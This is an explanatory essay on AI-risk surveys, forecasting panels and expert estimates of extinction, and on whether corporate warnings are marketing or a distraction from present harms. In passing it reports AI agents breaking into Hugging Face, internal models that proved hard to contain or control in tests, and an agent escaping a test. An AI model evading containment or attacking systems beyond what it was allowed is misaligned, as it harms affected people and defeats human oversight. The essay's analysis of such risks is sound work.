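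Progress is most likely faster than in the slow scenario in mathematics and software, but still close to it in most physical work. That makes the slow scenario's 0.08% hard to defend as a central estimate for 2030, but it doesn't justify the full 1%.

A forecaster could ignore the institute's moderate scenario and average the other two, weighted by how likely each one is. A 25% chance of rapid progress then gives a 4% risk of catastrophe by 2100, and a 50% chance gives 6%. An early version of the panel's report seemed to supply the weight for the rapid scenario. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like that scenario.

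The institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. That is a forecast of a vote share, and two experts could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might see a 23% chance of rapid progress and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it happens. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

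Some participants seem to have made the same mistake as the report, and one superforecaster admitted making it. Nobody can tell which question each person was answering, so the 23% can't serve as a weight.

The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out the problem. It defended the question itself, arguing that the panel can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress actually was rapid. It also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal largely accepted this. As a remedy, titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and asking about the vote separately.

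Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option, and put the chance of AI gaining the abilities in that scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. That estimate may yet prove right about household robots, which can load a dishwasher in the slow scenario, but it already looks badly wrong about software.

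## What surveys of AI experts show

The forecasting panel has a few hundred experts, while surveys of AI researchers reach thousands. People on both sides of the debate quote these surveys too. In one, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

These findings are compatible because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people. Someone can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

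### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* describes the 2024 results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared by December 2026, so people still quote the 2023 survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI researchers' answers to four questions about extremely bad outcomes. In October 2023, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) did. Nearly all of them answered the question about machines that outperform humans, and each was also randomly assigned one of the other three.

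| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that it happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

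The median was twice as high when the question mentioned losing control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the groups were large and random, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

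Wording affected other answers even more. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same chance by 2116.

Like the forecasters, AI researchers have underestimated progress. They expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, for AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The AI-assisted proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, came after about three years. Underestimating progress doesn't show whether their estimates of extinction risk were too low or too high.

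Campaigners sometimes overstate the survey's results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome as part of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. The figure isn't cherry-picked, since the other three questions produced higher ones, from 41% to 51%. But 62% of respondents to this question put the chance below 10%, so it doesn't show a consensus. The 70% who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority would have supported the claim better.

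Sceptics could also cite the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, an assumption not every AI researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

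The assumption can mislead readers. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance of disaster if machines that outperform humans exist, but only a 20% chance that they ever will. That researcher's overall estimate is 1%, and a headline reporting 5% would overstate it fivefold. But of the four questions in the table, only the one about such machines contains the assumption. The medians for the other three were just as high or higher, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%.

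Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, a broader complaint that is harder to answer. Nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. When Grace and colleagues did name a cause, the estimates went up. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main AI ethics conferences, whose members might have had other priorities.

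Katja Grace, who leads the survey, does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, but she thinks AI researchers' guesses are still worth knowing because people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim even if all its forecasts are badly wrong.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, which could matter a lot because 85% of the people contacted did not answer. About 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely as others to respond, they would make up only about 18% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

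Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people would not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit when it did. She also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because of strong views on the subject.

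This is a convincing answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%. But if people who have hardly thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not owe much to their expertise. Perhaps people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. Grace replies to a version of this worry by noting that anyone who meant a tiny number could have entered 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought doesn't seem to lower the estimate. But this pattern could also arise because people who find a danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

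### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports researchers' answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, asked this instead of asking for probabilities, which they thought hid how uncertain and varied researchers' views were.

They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, including some social scientists who study AI, and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. By that measure, response bias could be a bigger problem here than in the AI Impacts survey.

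Of the 4,260 people surveyed, 3,718 answered the open question. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer up to three. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%.

The 3% figure for existential risk is low, but no worry was very common, and the ranking depends on how the researchers divided up the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Combined with existential risk, these would come to as much as 12%, more than any single category on the list. But consistency would require merging malicious use with misuse too, which would give up to 20.5%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned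 about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% doesn't tell the full story, and notes that more people worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Because the categories describe causes and not the size of the harm, "malicious use" could cover anything from a fake invoice to an engineered pandemic.

Even if the categories were perfect, the University College London result would be compatible with the AI Impacts result. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, three of them could worry about extinction most, while the other 97 worry more about something already happening, such as deepfakes, or something they feel able to influence. AI Impacts would report a median risk of 5%, and University College London would report that 3% worry most about extinction.

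Real researchers seem to think much like these imaginary ones. AI Impacts also asked its respondents how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% or 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

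O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but this goes beyond their data. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%). Some of the others may have left out extinction because they don't expect artificial general intelligence, not because they would trust it.

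Researchers' worries may also have changed since the survey, which ran in June and July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that this was before companies released reasoning models. It was also two years before agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by the end of 2030.

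The 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi survey in late 2025. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings without giving the most famous experts undue influence. Each expert rated the severity of risks within their own expertise by dividing 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody takes additional measures against the risks, and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

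| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A chance of more than one in five within about five years is far above anything in the AI Impacts survey, but "catastrophic" has a much broader meaning here. It includes any risk that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

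These thresholds are far from equivalent. Setting a million deaths equal to $100 billion values each life at $100,000, while American regulators use figures above $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a similar disaster would count as catastrophic with less than 0.2% of the deaths required by the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds might not match and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm because it was easier to quantify. Intangible harm has no numerical threshold, so two experts could agree about what will happen to democracy and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

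The threshold for catastrophe affects what governments should do. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is surely right if catastrophe means a million deaths. But a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, or about $2 billion a year. Societies regularly tolerate risks of that size, which is roughly a tenth of what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025.

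Combining the risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because they overlap a great deal. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers makes most of the other risks worse. Treating 18 risks with a 10% chance each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

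The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply a chance of about 16% that by 2031 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The financial threshold is the same as in the Delphi study, but the death threshold is 20,000 times lower, and any kind of event caused by AI counts. The panel's figure should therefore be well above the Delphi figure for any one risk, but it is lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

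The two sets of estimates probably differ for several reasons. Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the panel's figures are medians, and in the AI Impacts survey the average answer to the main extinction question was more than three times the median. The panel forecast a single event, whereas some of the Delphi risks, such as inequality and unemployment, would do their damage gradually. The panel also had no category for intangible harm. Finally, the two groups of experts may disagree about how dangerous AI is, though none of the other explanations involves such a disagreement.

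Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". An order of magnitude is the difference between 2% and 20%, so this agreement is not very reassuring.

Comparisons within the study are more useful because all the experts used the same scale. They expected pragmatic measures to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by almost half and the risk from competition by more than half, but to leave all 24 risks above 5%. The experts' greatest concerns were not always the risks they considered most severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity.

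### Who chooses to answer

The highest estimates come from people who already think the danger is serious. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the average was 34%, and nine said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

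The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics, but that can hardly explain a fivefold difference. People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend their careers trying to reduce it, so a survey of those who do would give a high median whether the true risk was 25% or 0.25%, as the organisers more or less acknowledged. The figures are useful for learning what safety leaders believe and want to fund, but they shouldn't be quoted as the view of "AI experts".

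An even clearer example comes from a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Audience members answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, both before and after the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

| Group | Date | Median probability |
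|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | March 2026 | 40–60% |
| Harvard audience after the talk | March 2026 | 60–80% |

The Harvard question asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers a little. But most of the gap between 5% and about 50% existed before Soares spoke, and the most likely reason is that people who choose to attend a talk predicting human extinction are not typical.

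Selection can also lower estimates of the risk, because someone who expected AI to kill everyone might well have chosen not to work on building it. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers. Neither group is neutral, and there may be no group that knows a lot about AI and has no stake in the answer.

### Does knowing more make people worry more?

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 AI academics, engineers and safety researchers, about 10% of those emailed.

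Many of the experts in Field's survey did not know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed figures 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

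Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. His evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field had also attended. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the other respondents, so they may have produced much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

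Field also had his respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or another technology, but it made no clear difference to their views. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect some effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The Harvard audience did change its mind after the talk, and the people who knew least changed most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Before the talk, though, people who knew a lot had given much the same estimates as people who knew little, which does not fit Field's explanation.

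The sceptics in Field's survey could argue in turn that the most worried participants, who were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, may worry because they don't know how the systems work. The correlation is too weak to show which side is missing something.

In his survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They evidently think that a fear can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. A single yes-or-no question about whether fears about AI are overblown would not capture that view.

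### Asking the machines

In November 2026, the psychologist Kauk put the main AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, as reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

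The models' apparent consensus shouldn't count as 241 more expert opinions, because language models learn from text that people have written, including reports of the AI Impacts survey and much argument about it. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like are mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and other explanations may draw on the same material without mentioning it. Developers also train their models on similar text and adjust the models' answers on sensitive subjects. Adding the models' answers to the human ones would therefore count some opinions twice. Kauk himself thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

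The finding that more expensive models gave higher estimates is harder to dismiss, because price is a rough guide to capability. The estimates rose from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may assess more accurately what such systems could do, or they may just have memorized more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing this by training models on text with the published estimates removed and then asking them again.

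## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve companies and crowd out present harms

Experts who work for AI companies have the largest stake in whether fears about AI are overblown, and their warnings get the most attention. Critics argue that fear is good for the companies' business and that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Either criticism could be right even if the danger is real.

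### Fear as advertising

Most companies play down the dangers of their products. AI companies might gain from doing the opposite, because a product powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably also be useful for ordinary business tasks such as accounting. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. The linguist Emily Bender sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, accused it of fear-based marketing, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports.

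In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) doubts that the warnings are purely cynical and thinks many of the people who make them believe them. But he worries that the warnings distract from fraud, abuse imagery and deepfakes, whether or not anyone intends it. He also objects to reports that an AI has "gone rogue", because they shift the blame away from the company that failed to secure it. In October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball added that the industry had set the terms of the debate, since most people assume that the people who build AI know best whether it will kill everyone.

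Ball's argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, so proof of sincerity doesn't answer it. His point about expertise is strong. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September debate, how AI would cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, an example any newspaper reader could have given. Researchers also don't learn how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous model by learning to train one. But employees do know more than outsiders about how unreleased models behave, and the early steps of the argument for catastrophe depend on that behavior.

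### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating their customers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

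The lawsuit suggests how warnings could be profitable even if they frighten customers. Suppose two rivals each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, and neither gains customers because the other does the same. If both halved their spending, each would keep its customers and save $5 billion a year, but if only one did, it would fall behind. A greedy executive would therefore want everyone to slow down together but would never slow down first.

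An executive who sincerely feared AI would make much the same call for a joint slowdown, so the call is weak evidence of motive. The complaint itself cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei publicly asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, which people forming a cartel don't usually do, though a waiver would also make a profitable agreement legal. Altman said that the work need not wait for an exemption, which is closer to what the plaintiffs fear.

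The plaintiffs don't argue that the danger is invented, either. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if its safety is left to private agreements between companies.

Some people also suspect that companies want regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. Compliance that costs $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Regulation can have this effect, but the suspicion fits only some of the companies' behaviour. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, while Anthropic endorsed the weaker one that became law in 2025, which puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically minimised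 the risks of their products. It also cites whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Such agreements would be hard to reconcile with a strategy of spreading fear.

### Warnings that cost something

A warning is better evidence of what someone believes if they lose something by giving it. By that standard, the most quoted corporate warning is nearly worthless as evidence. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38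 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Some of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing would make bad advertising, though. Nolan quotes warnings that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone other than investors.

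The timing of Anthropic's statements is no more informative. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company filed a confidential draft for its share sale on 1 June and published an argument for keeping the option of a pause three days later. That can be read as publicity for the sale or as honesty that put it at risk.

Coxon's warning is harder to explain as marketing. He resigned on 8 September after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that his colleagues' fears were not a "marketing stunt" and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science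 at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which companies preparing to sell shares do not usually want their staff to say.

Almost everyone in this debate has something to gain. Coxon gave up a job, but he also became famous, and he may still own shares in his former employers. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he too has gained a larger audience. Authors sell books both by predicting doom and by mocking such predictions.

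The employees who spoke anonymously to Axios probably come closest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

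The sources are anonymous, so they get no fame, and many presumably own shares that would lose value if their employer stopped releasing models. But Mills does not say how many employees hold this view, and alarmed people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Her report also contains the claim that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, which could help their marketing. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even at a cost.

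All this is fairly good evidence that many insiders are sincerely afraid. Marcus thinks every warning of extinction brings in more venture capital, but he accepts that at least some companies really believe what they say. Their sincerity doesn't show that their fears are justified. Hinton called Hubinger's 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

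### Why motive does not settle truth

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning is not evidence. Suppose the company would issue it 60% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if not. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should move to about 12% on hearing the warning. Learning that the company profits from fear is therefore a reason to ignore its warning, but not to go below 10%. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a camp for people who think that AI bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us anyway.

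Self-interest is also a reason to discount reassurances. Altman was criticising a competitor's product when he complained about fear-based marketing, and five months later he agreed with that competitor about slowing down. Nick Clegg dismissed speculative dangers while he was in charge of Meta's relations with governments. Having an interest doesn't make Altman, Clegg or Amodei wrong, but the tests, incidents and forecasts described earlier are much better evidence than anyone's character.

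### The claim of distraction

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the journal Nature urged people in an editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Nature argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between countries to build AI and lets a narrow group of technologists and executives dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people investing heavily in AI. Others wanted attention to go to misinformation, biased systems and lost privacy.

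Critics still claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of AI's harms. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, critics lamented that Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-time advocate for workers, had begun to worry about superintelligence.

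Swoboda and colleagues checked each step of the argument and found most poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it were still receiving funding. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, since the two kinds of risk can call for different remedies. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this group has an interest too.

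### Ten thousand readers of headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

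On a five-point scale, headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point. If the claim that such warnings distract from immediate harms were right, the headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
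| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only clear fall was in ratings of impact in the second study, and it just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough to expect a few false positives. The fall did not reappear in the third study, which was larger. That study's result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction would be small. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

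This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate extinction higher without rating fraud lower, but a newspaper has one front page, a legislature has a limited number of committee days, and a foundation can't give the same $10 million to two causes. Years of coverage could also shift attention in ways that five headlines can't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

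### What legislators did

The laws legislators pass are a better test of whether talk of extinction has dominated their attention. If it had, they should have passed rules about catastrophes and neglected other harms.

| Measure | Aimed at | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | Makes publication a crime, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim's request | Law since May 2025 |
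| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophes, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Signed September 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots | Operators must have a procedure for suicidal users and remind children that they are talking to a machine | Signed October 2025 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals (US) | Dangerous frontier models | Would create a federal regulator that could block models | Not law by early December 2026 |

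Lawmakers do not appear to have neglected present harms. California's legislature passed the law on catastrophes and the law on chatbots in the same session, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them two weeks apart. The law on chatbots also lets injured users sue, while the law on catastrophes mostly requires companies to write and publish documents. The only one of these measures to become federal law deals with a present harm.

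Bills on present harms do fail, but it isn't clear that fears of extinction are the reason. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots on the day he signed SB 243, saying it might keep minors off chatbots altogether. Delays in passing laws are better evidence that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Researchers knew by 2019 that nearly all deepfake videos were pornographic, yet Congress didn't act until 2025. But for most of the first four years of that delay, few politicians had heard that AI might cause extinction, so something else must explain much of it.

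We can't know whether legislators would have passed the same laws sooner, or passed more of them, if nobody had mentioned extinction. The balance may also be shifting toward catastrophic risk. Sanders said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Transformer's December 2026 survey of the three federal proposals called them the strongest AI bills yet. If the next Congress passes one of these and lets bills on deepfakes and chatbots die for lack of time, the critics will have a much stronger case.

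So far, rules on catastrophic risks and rules on present harms seem to have advanced together, partly because they face the same opposition. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws threatened both, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. The two would compete most directly if Congress passed a weak federal law on frontier models in exchange for a ban on state laws, including those on chatbots. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

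### The reverse charge

People who worry about catastrophe can also complain that present harms distract from larger risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. On that view, a newspaper that covers only harms with known victims will neglect the largest risks, because nobody has suffered from them yet.

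The opposite charge, that present harms crowd out catastrophic risks, has at least as much support from recent politics. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, he argued partly that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as harmful. He signed several bills on deepfakes around the same time. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to propose a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to spare laws that protect children, with no such exemption for laws on frontier models. Present harms are easier to legislate about because victims and their parents can testify before a committee, and politicians can then say that they have dealt with AI.

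Some measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, as the accumulative view holds. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are useful whether a chatbot encourages suicide or an agent escapes from a test. But governments that want to address both kinds of harm still have to pay for some separate measures, because a procedure for suicidal users does nothing to contain an agent, and a secure training cluster does not help a teenager targeted with a faked nude photograph.
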